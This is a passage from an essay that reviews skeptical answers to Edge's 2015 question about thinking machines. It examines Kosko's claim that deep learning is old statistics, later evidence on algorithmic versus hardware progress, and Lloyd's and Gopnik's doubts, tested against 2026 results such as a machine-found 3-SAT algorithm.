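# Skeptical answers to Edge's 2015 question about machines that think

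## The question Edge asked in 2015 and the skeptics who answered it

Edge is a website about science and ideas that the New York literary agent John Brockman started in 1997. It continued the Reality Club, an informal group that met from 1981 to 1996 in Chinese restaurants, artists' lofts and investment banks. Members presented their work on the understanding that others would challenge it, according to an interview with Brockman on Edge (2018). Once a year until 2018, Brockman asked a large circle of scientists, philosophers, writers and artists a single question and published their short answers together. The first question listed on Edge, from 1998, is "What questions are you asking yourself?" In January 2015 the question was "What do you think about machines that think?"

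In his introduction to Edge's *What Do You Think About Machines That Think?* (2015), Brockman wrote that philosophers in the 1980s had argued over whether computers could "really" think, refer or be conscious, but that people were now discussing how to deal with forms of AI that many believed already existed. He mentioned the philosopher Nick Bostrom's idea of superintelligence, a machine much more capable than people at nearly all mental tasks, and the astronomer Martin Rees's phrase "Our Final Hour". He also quoted the physicist Stephen Hawking, who had just said that full artificial intelligence "could spell the end of the human race". Brockman asked whether AIs would expect civil rights and what kind of government they would choose for us. He wanted all this discussed "with rigor", so he asked contributors to set aside movies such as *2001*, *Blade Runner* and *The Matrix*, as well as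 Alan Turing, the founder of the theory of computing.

Hawking had given his warning a few weeks earlier. The BBC's *Stephen Hawking warns artificial intelligence could end mankind* reports that it came up in an interview about his new speech software, which used a basic form of AI. He argued that a machine able to match people could redesign itself at an ever increasing rate, while slow biological evolution would hold humans back. The same report includes a milder view from Rollo Carpenter, who made the conversation program Cleverbot. Carpenter expected full AI within a few decades and thought people would stay in charge of it "for a decently long time".

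Brockman received 186 answers, totaling about 131,500 words. They became his 576-page book *What to Think About Machines That Think*, which went on sale in October 2015. Most contributors were not computer specialists. In *Edge.org contributors discuss the future of AI*, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on the risks of advanced AI, counted only 32 argumentative essays by computer scientists and software engineers. Some of these contributors were worried, including Stuart Russell, who wrote that capable machines with the wrong values could cause "species-ending problems".

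Contributors did not see the other responses before they sent in their own, as the computer scientist Steve Omohundro (2015) mentions in *Edge Essay*, so their answers cannot be rebuttals of one another, though many sound that way. When a contributor seems to reply to Russell or to Bostrom, he or she is responding to a view in general circulation at the time, for example in Hawking's interview or in "The Myth of AI", a conversation that Edge had published shortly before.

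### What AI could do in January 2015

The most striking recent progress was in recognizing what photographs show. The standard test was a yearly competition that Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues (2014) describe in *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge*. The organizers collected more than a million photographs from the internet and paid people online to mark each with one of 1,000 categories. Competitors used these examples to build their programs, then ran them on new photographs whose categories the organizers kept secret. A program could make five guesses per photograph and failed only if none was right. The winner's error rate fell from 28.2 percent in 2010 to 6.7 percent in 2014, according to Birchfield (2026), *Introduction to Computer Vision*. A person who had practiced for the test got 5.1 percent wrong.

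A program passed that mark in February 2015, weeks after the Edge answers appeared, with an error rate of 4.94 percent. *Delving Deep into Rectifiers* (2015), which reports the result, warns that a better score on this test does not make machine vision better than human vision in general. People lost points largely because they could not tell similar categories apart (the test has 120 breeds of dog) or did not realize that a category existed.

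Programs had also begun to describe pictures in sentences. *Show and Tell* (Vinyals, Toshev and colleagues, 2014) presented a Google program that scored 59 on a measure of how much its wording overlapped with people's descriptions. The previous best score on the same pictures was 25, and people score about 69. In his Edge answer, which MIRI excerpts, the roboticist Rodney Brooks gave the example of a program that correctly labels an image as a baby with a stuffed toy. He thought this was far better than specialists would have predicted five years earlier, but that the program was still much less competent than a person who could give the same label.

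The public knew Watson, the IBM program that had won the television quiz *Jeopardy!* in 2011, and the talking assistants on their phones. Contributors disagreed about how significant these advances were. One answer on Edge credited machines with "superhuman levels of performance" in recognizing voices, handwriting and images, and in general knowledge quizzes. The psychologist Gary Marcus (2015), in *Machines Won't Be Thinking Anytime Soon*, called the phone assistants only modestly better than ELIZA, a simple conversation program of the 1960s. He wrote that translation programs were fast but mediocre and could not answer basic questions about the text they had just translated.

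Neural networks were behind the image programs and much of the argument on Edge. A neural network is a program made of many simple connected units. Each unit takes in numbers, multiplies each by an adjustable setting called a parameter, adds the results and passes on a number that depends on the total. A photograph can go straight into such a program because it is already a grid of numbers. In a common black-and-white format, Birchfield explains, each point has a value from 0 for black to 255 for white.

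A network acquires its parameters through training, not by having someone write them in. The electrical engineer Bart Kosko (2015) gives the plainest account of this on Edge, in *Thinking Machines = Old Algorithms On Faster Computers*. Suppose you want a network to pick out your face. You collect pictures with your face in them, which you label 1, and pictures without it, which you label 0. At the start, the network's output is close to random. If it gives 0.3 for a picture of you, the error is 0.7, because the label is 1. A method called backpropagation then works out how a small change in each parameter would affect the error, and the program shifts every parameter slightly in the direction that reduces it. After thousands or millions of rounds, the output is near 1 for your face and near 0 otherwise. If the training has gone well, this also holds for pictures that were not among the examples.

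That is supervised learning, so called because someone has supplied the right answers as labels. With unlabeled data, a program can only look for structure. Kosko's example is k-means clustering, which sorts data points into a chosen number of groups so that similar points end up together. He says it underlies Google News. Such a program can put a hundred articles about one election in a single group without anyone having labeled them by topic.

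The "deep" in "deep learning" refers to the number of layers in a neural network, a less profound meaning than the term suggests. In *Shallow Learning*, the physicist and engineer Seth Lloyd (2015) recalls that before he learned this, he hoped machines would reveal something about truth, beauty and love. A network's units are arranged in layers, and each layer takes its input from the one before. *Artificial Intelligence Will Make You Smarter*, by the neuroscientist Terrence Sejnowski (2015), reports that computers in the 1980s could simulate only a few hundred units, with a single "hidden" layer between input and output. More layers allow a network to learn more abstract features. In an image program, roughly speaking, early layers come to respond to edges and later ones to eyes or wheels.

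### Three claims that sound alike

Call an answer skeptical if it denies that machines think, or that danger from them is pressing. Brockman's introduction had put thinking and danger into one question, so it is easy to take a denial of either for a denial of both. In fact there are three separate claims in play:

- Machines can never think.
- The machines of 2015 do not think.
- Danger from machines is not pressing.

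Someone who denies that the machines of 2015 thought may still expect later ones to. Nor does that denial directly imply anything about danger, because a machine might do harm without thinking. The computer scientist Jon Kleinberg and the economist Sendhil Mullainathan, in a passage that MIRI quotes, feared first of all that people would hand machines decisions "that they don't have the intelligence to make". The neuroscientist Tomaso Poggio, in the same selection, looked forward to machines that think and was not afraid of them.

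Few contributors said outright that thinking machines are impossible. The psychologist Arnold Trehub (2015) did so in three sentences in *Machines (Humanly Constructed Artifacts) Cannot Think*. He argued that thinking requires a point of view, meaning one's own perspective on the things in the world that one's inner symbols refer to, and that no machine has one. When a computer prints "rain", the reader, not the computer, connects the word with wet weather. Trehub added that such machines had been extremely important aids to human thought.

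Emanuel Derman (2015), in *I Think That Machines Can't Think*, reached a similar verdict by way of Spinoza. Derman, a professor of financial engineering, took from the philosopher Stuart Hampshire's book on Spinoza the rule that one should explain mental things only by mental causes and physical things only by physical causes. A strict follower of Spinoza would say that embarrassment is the mental description and blushing the physical one, and that neither causes the other, even though we commonly say that a man blushed because he was embarrassed. A machine is a physical arrangement, and so long as Derman understands the physical explanation of how it works, he will say that it does not think. His position is more conditional than his title suggests. He called it "just a matter of faith" and said he might have to give it up if someone convincingly showed matter to be the cause of mind, or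 mind of matter.

The historian of science George Dyson (2015) made a narrower argument in *Analog...The Revolution That Dares Not Speak Its Name*. He argued that no single deterministic machine, one whose every step follows strictly from the step before, will ever think as people do. He did not extend this claim to networks of such machines.

Marcus saw no limit in principle to building machines that think. "Carbon isn't magical", he wrote, and he suspected that silicon would do just as well. But he did not think that it would happen soon, or that the machines of 2015 were getting appreciably closer.

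The best-known skeptics in the collection are harder to classify. Besides Kosko and Lloyd, they include the developmental psychologist Alison Gopnik, the AI researcher Roger Schank, and the physicist Freeman Dyson, George Dyson's father. Gopnik (2015) argued in *Can Machines Ever Be As Smart As Three-Year-Olds?* that children learn in ways machines do not. Schank (2015) maintained in *Machines That Think Are In The Movies* that programs like Watson understand nothing and that nobody needs to fear them. Freeman Dyson's answer, *I Could Be Wrong* (2015), is three sentences long.

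| Author | Can machines ever think? | Do the machines of 2015 think? | Is danger pressing? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kosko | Does not rule it out, but bets on more of the same | No | No: sums are unlikely to "wake up" and take over |
| Lloyd | No claim | No flat denial; their learning is "conceptually shallow" | No claim about catastrophe; uneasy about data collection |
| Gopnik | Leaves it open | They are no match for small children, "at least for now" | No claim |
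| Schank | "Cannot think", but also "not any time soon" | No | No: there is nothing to be frightened of |
| Freeman Dyson | Not likely in the foreseeable future | No | Only indirectly: he calls the question irrelevant |

On balance, Schank seems to have meant that no method in use at the time led to thinking machines, which is closer to Marcus's view than to Trehub's. His statement that "Machines cannot think" sounds like Trehub, but his next sentence is a forecast about timing, which would be pointless if thinking machines were impossible. A year earlier, when Edge asked which scientific idea was ready for retirement, Schank (2014) said in *Artificial Intelligence* that a robot just like a person "will never appear in reality". But he was referring to copies of human beings, and he added that nobody had ever really tried to build one.

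### What "think" means

Another difficulty is that two of the three claims depend on the word "think", which contributors used in different ways. Peter Norvig, then director of research at Google, wanted to drop it. In *Ask Not Can Machines Think, Ask How Machines Fit Into The Mechanisms*, Norvig (2015) borrowed a remark from the Dutch computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra that whether machines can think is about as relevant as whether submarines can swim. Norvig pointed out that submarines swim in Russian but not in English, and the only difference is how speakers of each language use the verb.

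The point about languages is Norvig's own. Dijkstra (1984) made the comparison in passing in his talk *The threats to computing science*, while complaining that Turing and other founders had confused the young field with loose talk about brains. Norvig used it more constructively, to set aside the verb "think" and ask what machines do and whether that should frighten anyone. He concluded that the most serious concern was rapid loss of jobs. Gopnik also quoted the submarine remark that month, in a newspaper column, *What a Child Can Teach a Smart Computer* (2015). She replaced the question with one she could study, whether machines can learn as well as three-year-olds.

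Others kept the word "think" but argued that its meaning is unstable. Brooks (2015), in *Mistaking Performance For Competence Misleads Estimates Of AI's 21st Century Promise*, called it a suitcase word, the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky's term for a word into which people pack many meanings. César Hidalgo (2015), in *Machines Don't Think, But Neither Do People*, treated thinking as something that whole systems do, so neither a single person nor a single machine thinks. Maximilian Schich (2015), in *Machines Mostly Steal Thoughts But Open A New Era Of Exploration*, wrote that machines increasingly do things that people considered thinking until machines did them, an idea he credited to the computer designer Danny Hillis.

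The five skeptics did not share a definition either. Freeman Dyson offered none. Lloyd described the computers that sift our personal data as "thinking about what we are up to" and criticized only what they learn. Schank came closest to offering a test. He said intelligence requires knowing why things happen and what emotions they stir up, and being able to predict the consequences of actions. A later program could in principle show all of these abilities. Kosko based his denial that machines think on the arithmetic inside them, so he could still reply that such a program had only added and multiplied.

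## Kosko: old algorithms on faster computers

Kosko explained how the programs of 2015 worked in more detail than the other four skeptics, and he based his case against machine thought on those details. He began by claiming that machines "approximate functions". A function here is a rule that gives one output for each input. For example, a calculator's square-root button turns 9 into 3. His face detector turns an image into a probability, which he regarded as the same kind of thing, although it takes vastly more computation.

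The two most popular methods for finding such functions, k-means clustering and backpropagation, were decades old. Kosko argued that both are special cases of a standard statistical method called expectation-maximization (EM), so "any purported intelligence involved is just ordinary statistics after all". EM climbs the nearest hill of probability and almost always stops at its top, which may not be the highest. Since the methods were old, he reasoned, the progress must have come from hardware through Moore's law, the doubling of circuit density every two years or so. He saw no thinking in the methods, however impressive their results, because they consist mainly of additions and multiplications.

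Kosko makes a deflationist argument, trying to show that what looks like machine thinking is something ordinary. His mathematics is sound, with a qualification or two, and his history has held up better than one might expect, though not entirely. The weak step is the last one, where he concludes from the arithmetic that the machines don't think.

### The mathematics

EM fits a model to data when some of the information is missing. Suppose you have the heights of a thousand adults and want the average for men and for women, but nobody recorded who was which. If you knew the sexes, you could calculate the averages, and if you knew the averages, you could make a fair guess at the sexes. EM starts with a guess at the averages and alternates between two steps. The expectation step uses the current averages to calculate the probability that each person is a man or a woman. The maximization step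 recalculates the averages, counting each person partly in each group, in proportion to those probabilities.

In symbols, let y be the observed data, h the hidden part, θ the model's parameters and θₙ their current values. The aim is to make the log-likelihood L(θ) = ln p(y | θ) as large as possible. This is the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the data we actually have. The expectation step forms the function

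Q(θ) = the average of ln p(y, h | θ), weighting each possible h by p(h | y, θₙ)

and the maximization step chooses the θ that makes Q largest. To see why this helps, note that L(θ) = Q(θ) + H(θ), where H(θ) is minus the same weighted average of ln p(h | y, θ). H has its lowest value at θₙ, so moving away from θₙ can never reduce it. Any change that raises Q must therefore raise L by at least as much. EM never goes downhill, but for the same reason it cannot cross a valley to reach a higher hill.

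k-means appears as a limiting case. Assume that the data points come from several bell curves with equal weight and the same variance σ², a measure of their width, but with unknown centers. The hidden part is which curve each point came from. In the expectation step, a curve with center c gets a share of the point y in proportion to exp(−(y − c)²/2σ²). Take the point 4 and two centers at 0 and 10. If σ² is 10, the nearer center gets 73 percent of the point. If σ² is 1, it gets 99.995 percent. As σ² shrinks to zero, the nearest center gets everything. The expectation step then amounts to assigning each point to its nearest center, and the maximization step to moving each center to the average of its points. Those are the two steps of k-means.

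K-means can stop at the nearest hill even when a higher one exists. Suppose it has to divide the points 0, 1, 10, 11, 20 and 21 into three groups. If the centers start at 0, 10 and 20, the points fall into neighboring pairs, and the centers move to 0.5, 10.5 and 20.5. Every point is then 0.5 from its center, so the sum of the squared distances is 6 × 0.25 = 1.5, and nothing changes after that. If the centers start at 0, 1 and 15.5 instead, the points 0 and 1 each get their own center, and the other four go to 15.5, which is already their average. The method stops at once with a sum of 101, because neither reassigning the points nor moving the centers changes anything. In practice, people run k-means from many starting positions and keep the best result.

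The claim about backpropagation comes from Kosko's own research. *Noise-enhanced convolutional neural networks* (Audhkhasi, Osoba and Kosko, 2016) restates and proves a theorem that the three first published in 2013. In the theorem, y is the correct label for an image, and the hidden part consists of the values in the network's middle layers. The usual measure of error is minus L, where L is the logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the correct label, so reducing the error is the same as raising L. H is at its lowest at θₙ, so its slope there is zero. L and Q must therefore have the same slope at that point, and a small step that raises one also raises the other.

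Strictly, this makes backpropagation a special case of *generalized* EM, which only has to increase Q at each step, whereas ordinary EM maximizes it. Kosko's Edge answer omits this distinction. The proof also treats the values in the middle layers as uncertain, although in an ordinary network the input fixes them exactly. A more important limitation, for his purposes, is that the proof uses almost nothing specific to neural networks. It needs a differentiable likelihood and a hidden variable, which a very simple model can have as well as a very elaborate one, so the theorem shows what kind of search backpropagation performs but not what that search will find.

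Audhkhasi and colleagues used the theorem to work out which kinds of random noise speed up training. On 1,000 images of handwritten digits, suitably chosen noise reduced the error measure by an average of 39 percent over the first 15 rounds, compared with 4 percent for noise added blindly. The benefit shrank as the number of images grew. In his Edge answer, Kosko mentions such noise among the "tweaks" that speed up the climb.

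### Was it only the hardware?

The dates that matter to Kosko's argument are right. James MacQueen gave k-means its name in 1967. K-means is a special case of EM, but EM got its name and general form only in 1977. Seppo Linnainmaa published the core calculation of backpropagation in 1970, and David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams made it famous in 1986. Kosko dates Joseph-Louis Lagrange's method for optimization under constraints to 1811, but Lagrange had already used it in a book of 1788, and the earlier date would strengthen Kosko's argument that the algorithms are old.

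He also appealed to Marvin Minsky's review of the field, *Steps Toward Artificial Intelligence* (1961), and found it humbling how little the algorithms had changed since. But Minsky divided the field into five very broad problem areas: search, pattern recognition, learning, planning and induction. Almost any later method, however new, will fall under one of them.

Two other Edge contributors also explained where deep learning came from. Sejnowski's account largely supports Kosko's. He wrote that the learning algorithms dated from the 1980s but had lacked computing power, which had since increased a millionfold, and data, which the internet now supplied. Data hardly figures in Kosko's explanation, except as something that faster computers can handle. Brooks agreed about the computers and the data but added that "critically" the new programs also relied on scientific innovations. Backpropagation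 had originally been practical with only two or three layers, so people had to design the early stages of processing by hand. By 2015 networks learned those stages too, and Brooks judged the results "spectacularly better" than those of three years before, a period in which Moore's law gives less than a threefold improvement. Brooks was as dismissive of runaway AI as Kosko, so this was a disagreement between two skeptics.

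Researchers have since tried to measure how much algorithms and hardware each contributed. They usually measure how much compute, meaning the number of arithmetic operations used in training, a program needs to reach a fixed level of performance. If a later program needs a tenth as much, better methods have produced a tenfold gain. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020) quotes an earlier comparison, made in 2013 by the researcher Katja Grace, that covered chess, go, physics simulations and other areas. She found that gains from algorithms were roughly 50 to 100 percent as large as those from hardware, though she considered these estimates optimistic.

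Early estimates were much higher for language models, which are neural networks trained to predict text. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), from Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, compared 231 models released since 2012. The compute needed to reach a given performance halved about every eight months, three times as fast as Moore's law. But compute and training data had grown even faster, so the paper attributed 60 to 95 percent of the improvement to them and the remaining 5 to 40 percent to new algorithms.

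That rate implies a gain of about 22,000 times between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to find its source. They replaced the improved components of a small modern language model with older ones, one at a time and then together, and measured how much more compute it needed. Most components made less than a twofold difference, and all the tested changes combined, including the move to a new overall design, made less than a tenfold difference at this small scale.

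Gundlach and colleagues then compared designs at different sizes. Before 2017 the standard design for language was the LSTM, which reads a text one word at a time and carries a running memory forward. The transformer, introduced by Google researchers that year, lets the network weigh every earlier word directly when it predicts the next one. Its advantage over the LSTM grew with scale, from about 8 times at a modest level of performance to 29 times at a higher one. They extended the trend to the compute budgets of 2023 and estimated a total gain of 3,360 times. The transformer accounted for a factor of 352, a better balance between network size and the amount of data for 3.7, and everything else for 2.6. At small scale, they put algorithmic progress over the period at perhaps 20 times, less than the 32 times that a decade of Moore's law provides.

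I would not rely on the exact figures, because the largest network in these experiments had 29 million parameters and the extrapolation covers about five orders of magnitude.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) also suggests that developers may have ended up with algorithms suited to large scale because they were scaling up. Still, the basic finding fits poorly with Kosko's division between algorithms and computers, because the transformer was a new design and most of its benefit appeared only with a great deal of compute.

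At the leading edge, compute has mattered most. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026), an analysis of 809 models released between late 2022 and early 2025, attributes 80 to 90 percent of the performance of the best models to compute. Between the top model at the start of the period and the top model at the end, compute grew nearly 5,000-fold, while methods shared across the field gave a gain of 7.5 times. These results seem to support Kosko's emphasis on computing power, but he would have been closer if he had predicted far more computers rather than faster ones. Moore's law would have supplied only about a doubling in that time. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the compute behind the largest models has grown about fivefold a year, against 1.4-fold for Moore's law. Companies got most of the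 increase by buying many more chips, and more specialized ones, and running them for longer.

Better data is another source of progress, separate from algorithms and computers. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, trained small models on combinations of public model designs and public text collections from 2019 to 2025. The newer text gave a 12-fold gain in efficiency, and the newer designs gave a 3.7-fold gain. They cautioned that the main value of the design changes was probably to make it possible to use larger amounts of compute, which a small experiment cannot show.

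Nobody has a firm figure for the overall rate. In February 2026, Anson Ho guessed in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* that better methods and data together cut the compute needed about tenfold a year, with a range from 2 to 50. In October 2026, Tadepalli found in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* that existing estimates still differed by an order of magnitude.

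Most of these figures leave out much of what reinforcement learning has added. In this kind of training, a program tries things and gets a reward when they work, with no labeled answer to copy. It was not new in 2015 either. Sejnowski described a backgammon program from 1995 that learned by playing itself, and a then-recent one that had learned Atari games from the screen and the score. Later, reinforcement learning was used on a large scale to train language models to work through a problem at length before answering. According to a summary in Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, these "reasoning models" were as big an improvement on some tests as the transformer.

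After all of this, backpropagation is still used to calculate how to change a transformer's parameters, whether the signal comes from the next word of a text or from a reward. Kosko's EM result fits the first case well, because a model that learns to predict text is raising the probability it gives to the words that follow. It fits reinforcement learning less directly, since the aim there is a high reward and not a high likelihood for existing data. Whether Kosko was right that there were no "fundamentally new algorithms" to come depends on what one counts, because the way networks adjust their parameters is old, but their design and much of what they train on are new.

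### From sums to thought

Even if Kosko had been right about all of the history, it would not follow that machines do not think. He wrote that thought occurs "at no one step or sweep" of training. That is probably true, but a whole can have properties that none of its steps has. No single firing of a nerve cell is a thought either. His conclusion also requires the premise that nothing made up entirely of sums can think, and he gives no argument for it.

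Another contributor rejected that premise. In *Thinking Does Not Imply Subjugating*, Pinker (2015) described thinking as "a kind of computation" and praised the philosopher Thomas Hobbes's line "Reasoning is but reckoning". On this view, we should expect to find arithmetic inside a thinking machine. Pinker's theory may be wrong, and he conceded that it had never explained subjective experience. He also did not say that the machines of 2015 thought, and he was as unworried about them as Kosko. But someone who rejects the theory needs a reason other than that the machine only adds and multiplies, because Pinker already accepts that it does.

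*Deflating Deflationism* (2025) finds the same flaw in more recent arguments against attributing minds to language models. These arguments tend to assume that the rival view is false. The paper defends only the modest view that some mental descriptions of these systems are appropriate, as long as they do not assume too much about the nature of mind.

Kosko's opening claim, that machines approximate functions, is too broad to distinguish thinkers from non-thinkers. A person who looks at photographs and says whether you are in them also turns inputs into outputs, and a function could describe that person's answers. Kosko did offer one real contrast with people, that backpropagation does not resemble the way synapses learn. He compared adjusting a parameter to choosing your next action by its minuscule effect on the interest rate of a 10-year US bond. But this difference would count against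 machine thought only if thinking required learning the way a brain does, which he would also have to argue.

EM and backpropagation also describe how a network gets its parameters, not what it does after training, when it runs without either. The same method can produce a face detector, a translator or a game player, so knowing the method does not tell you which one you have or how it works inside. To find out, you have to test or examine the network. Natural selection is arguably a kind of hill climbing too, and nobody concludes from this that brains do not think. The line Kosko quoted from Minsky can be read in a similar way. Minsky suggests that plain hill climbing on one level may sometimes appear on another as sudden jumps of "insight", which leaves open the possibility that the insight is real.

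Kosko expected machines to "get better at learning and recognizing ever richer patterns". They did, but by 2026 systems trained with backpropagation were also carrying out software and research tasks. Tadepalli cites measurements in which the length of tasks that leading models complete half the time, measured by the hours they take skilled humans, doubled every four to seven months. This progress could be called pattern recognition, but that label would not have helped anyone predict it.

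Kosko has since built such systems himself. In *The Agentic Leash*, Panda, Adigun and Kosko (2026) used language models as AI agents, systems that take a series of actions toward a goal. Their agents read a text, pick out its key nouns, decide which of these stand for important concepts, and then map how strongly each concept causes the others. The map settles into stable patterns, which direct the agents to further text. *The Agentic Leash* describes the language model as having "semi-autonomy" and the evolving map as having "a degree of autonomy", while the system as a whole stays on its "agentic leash". This role is more active than the one Kosko gave machines in 2015, but it is compatible with what he said then, because in his view a program can choose what to read next without thinking.

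## Lloyd and Gopnik: what learning from data leaves out

Kosko objected to how machines learn, whereas Lloyd and Gopnik were more concerned with what machines end up knowing. Lloyd called deep learning "informationally broad", because it analyzes vast amounts of data, but "conceptually shallow". His example was handwriting. The neural networks of the 1980s could not reliably tell a scrawled 7 from a scrawled 5. Researchers said then that they only needed much larger computers and millions of sample digits instead of thousands, and Lloyd granted that they had been right. He was happy for a computer to send an envelope to the right postal code, but he wrote that computers "can now tell us what our own neural networks knew all along", since anyone who can read could already read the digits.

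"Conceptually shallow" could mean that the machine has discovered nothing new, or that it doesn't understand what it is sorting. Both were true of a digit reader, which learned its categories from people's labels and could identify a 7 without understanding that 7 is more than 5. But a program might discover something that nobody knew and still not understand it. Lloyd's remark about our own neural networks concerns novelty, for which there is now a clear test.

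### A result that nobody knew

The test comes from 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some choice of true and false for n variables satisfies a list of conditions, each of the form "x or y or not z". The obvious method is to try all 2ⁿ combinations, about 10³⁰ of them for 100 variables. Cleverer methods need fewer steps, but the number still grows exponentially. In 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi proposed that this growth is unavoidable. Their exponential time hypothesis is that for some constant c above zero, every algorithm for 3-SAT needs at least 2^(cn) steps. Hundreds of later proofs that other problems are hard assume the hypothesis.

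It is false. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) gives a method whose exponent grows more slowly than any fixed fraction of n. An internal Claude model found the core algorithm on October 16, 2026, without human input, in 14 million tokens (words or pieces of words) of output. Anthropic's researchers then worked with Claude to improve the presentation. There is also a version of the proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. An OpenAI model reached a similar result independently, and OpenAI published first.

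*Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* (Majdoddin, 2026) describes an algorithm that first turns the problem into a very large sum. The sum is defined on a network of K nodes, with a line between every two nodes and a string of bits on every line. Each node has a table that gives a number for any combination of strings on its own lines. The algorithm must multiply the K numbers together for every possible assignment of strings and add up the products. With three nodes, this amounts to multiplying three matrices and adding up the diagonal of the result. Two tables that share a line must use the same string for it. The algorithm rewrites many of these agreement tests as a sum of positive and negative terms, each of which takes little computation when worked out in its own order. It then merges groups of nodes and repeats the procedure on the smaller network.

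Each level of this procedure squares the number of nodes that the method can handle and, in the version Majdoddin uses, multiplies the exponent per bit by 1/√2. Starting from two nodes and ignoring constants, j levels reach K = 2^(2^j) nodes and shrink the exponent by a factor of (1/√2)^j, which equals 1/√(log₂ K). Four levels, for example, reach 65,536 nodes and divide the exponent by four. This is where the square root in the final running time comes from:

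2^O(n · log log n / √log n)

The fraction multiplying n goes to zero, which is enough for a refutation, but it does so extremely slowly. With base-2 logarithms and no hidden constant, it is still 0.97 for a million variables and falls to 0.13 only at 2^10,000 variables. Majdoddin estimates that for general 3-SAT, even after his improvements, the proved bound would overtake the best existing methods at about 2^(8.6 billion) variables, while the visible universe has roughly 2^266 atoms.

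So nobody will run this algorithm, and it damages theory less than it first seemed to. Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026) show in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* that many of the old hardness results survive, with slightly weaker exponents, if we instead assume an older hypothesis from 1990. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) points out that the method gives nothing new for the traveling salesman problem, because translating that problem into 3-SAT creates too many variables.

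Still, the result contradicts Lloyd's sentence if we read that sentence as a claim about what such machines can do. We did not know this all along, and specialists had built a good deal of theory on the opposite assumption. Many experts were also wrong about matrix multiplication. The number of steps needed to multiply two n-by-n matrices grows roughly as n to some power, and they were confident that the power was 2. In November 2026 OpenAI proved that it is exactly 9/4, which astonished the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (*HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, 2026).

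A defender of Lloyd could reply that the model was trained on a great deal of human mathematics and combined pieces that people already had, which is probably true. Majdoddin's constructions use the eight-square identity, a classical piece of algebra, and Anthropic's list of references includes works on the octonions, the eight-dimensional number system the identity belongs to. But most human proofs also combine known pieces, and nobody knew this combination before.

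It is harder to say whether the model has the concepts in its proof. A proof checker accepts any valid argument, regardless of how it was produced. The computer scientists Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali posted simpler versions within days of the announcement, and *An elementary refutation of ETH* (Cook, 2026) reports another a month later. So the proof contains ideas that people can extract and reuse, which one would not expect from a lucky brute-force search, but this is only indirect evidence about the model. Such ideas are harder to extract from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis that the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge found with Claude in November 2026. It consists of 17 million lines of Lean, and according to *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* (Romero, 2026), Alpöge's attempt at a readable version passed 250,000 pages before he called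 it an "unreadable travesty of slop".

This would have embarrassed Gopnik less, because she had grouped proving theorems with chess among the things that clever people are proud of and that "turn out to be easy" for computers. She thought the ordinary learning of small children was hard for computers to match, and she gave four reasons, all of which researchers have since been able to test.

### How much data, and who prepared it

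Her first reason was the quantity of data. A baby can learn to say "kitty-cat" from a few examples, while a program needs an enormous number. This is still true of the leading language models, which learn from trillions of words, while a child hears fewer than 100 million by about age 13.

A better test of the principle is to give a machine only what a child gets. In the BabyLM competition, researchers train language models on at most 100 million words, or 10 million in a stricter version. *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (Warstadt, Mueller and colleagues, 2023) reports that the winning entries beat models trained on trillions of words when tested on grammar and some simple language tasks. Much of what those tests measure therefore does not require a huge text collection. But the follow-up, *Findings of the Second BabyLM Challenge* (Hu, Mueller and colleagues, 2024), found that entries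 which used more computation tended to do better. It also found that although children learn from what they see all the time, no entry beat the organizers' baselines in the contest for models that learn from pictures as well as text.

Vong, Wang and colleagues (2024) went further in *Grounded language acquisition through the eyes and ears of a single child*. They used 61 hours of video from a camera that one boy wore on his head, on and off, from the age of 6 months to 25 months. The video covered a small fraction of his waking life. They trained a network to match each image with what an adult was saying at the time, then gave it a word such as "ball" and four frames from the video. It picked the right frame about 62 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent for guessing. This is far short of a two-year-old's command of language, but it shows that a network with no special knowledge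 of objects or words can start to connect the two from a child's own experience. That weakens the claim that statistical learning needs internet-sized datasets to make any progress.

Gopnik's second reason was that people have already processed the data. They label the photographs, and before that, someone has reduced the confusing visible world to a neat picture with a cat in the middle.

The labels turned out to be unnecessary. When a language model predicts the next word, the text itself supplies the answer, and an image program can do something similar with parts of a picture. Orhan and Lake (2024), in *Learning high-level visual representations from a child's perspective without strong inductive biases*, trained networks this way on about 200 hours of video from a head camera that one child wore at times over two years. Nobody had labeled or composed the video. On average, the best of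 these networks did about 70 percent as well on standard visual tests as a strong network trained on the labeled photographs of ImageNet.

Her deeper point holds up better, because text already contains people's thinking. People decided that one kind of weather was worth naming "hurricane", and a textbook explains what warms the ocean and what follows. A model that learns to predict such text benefits from these categories and explanations, even if nobody has labeled any of it. Developers then add examples of good answers and people's judgments of which answers are better. Training on problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics, relies less on this human help, but it normally starts from a model already trained on the text.

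### Brahe, Kepler and Newton

The third reason matters most for Lloyd's other sense of "shallow", the lack of any grasp of the subject. Gopnik wrote that one can generalize only "in a limited way" from statistical learning, the search for regularities rather than the testing of explanations. The astronomer Tycho Brahe could use his many observations to predict where the stars would be, but Johannes Kepler's theory let him make kinds of predictions that Brahe's tables could never have supplied.

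Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) turned this into an experiment, more or less, in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* One of them is Sendhil Mullainathan, who had himself answered the Edge question. They simulated a large number of solar systems and trained a transformer to predict the next position of each planet from its earlier ones. It became very accurate. Then they asked whether it had learned the reason for the orbits, which is Newton's law that the force between two bodies is proportional to

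m₁m₂ / r²

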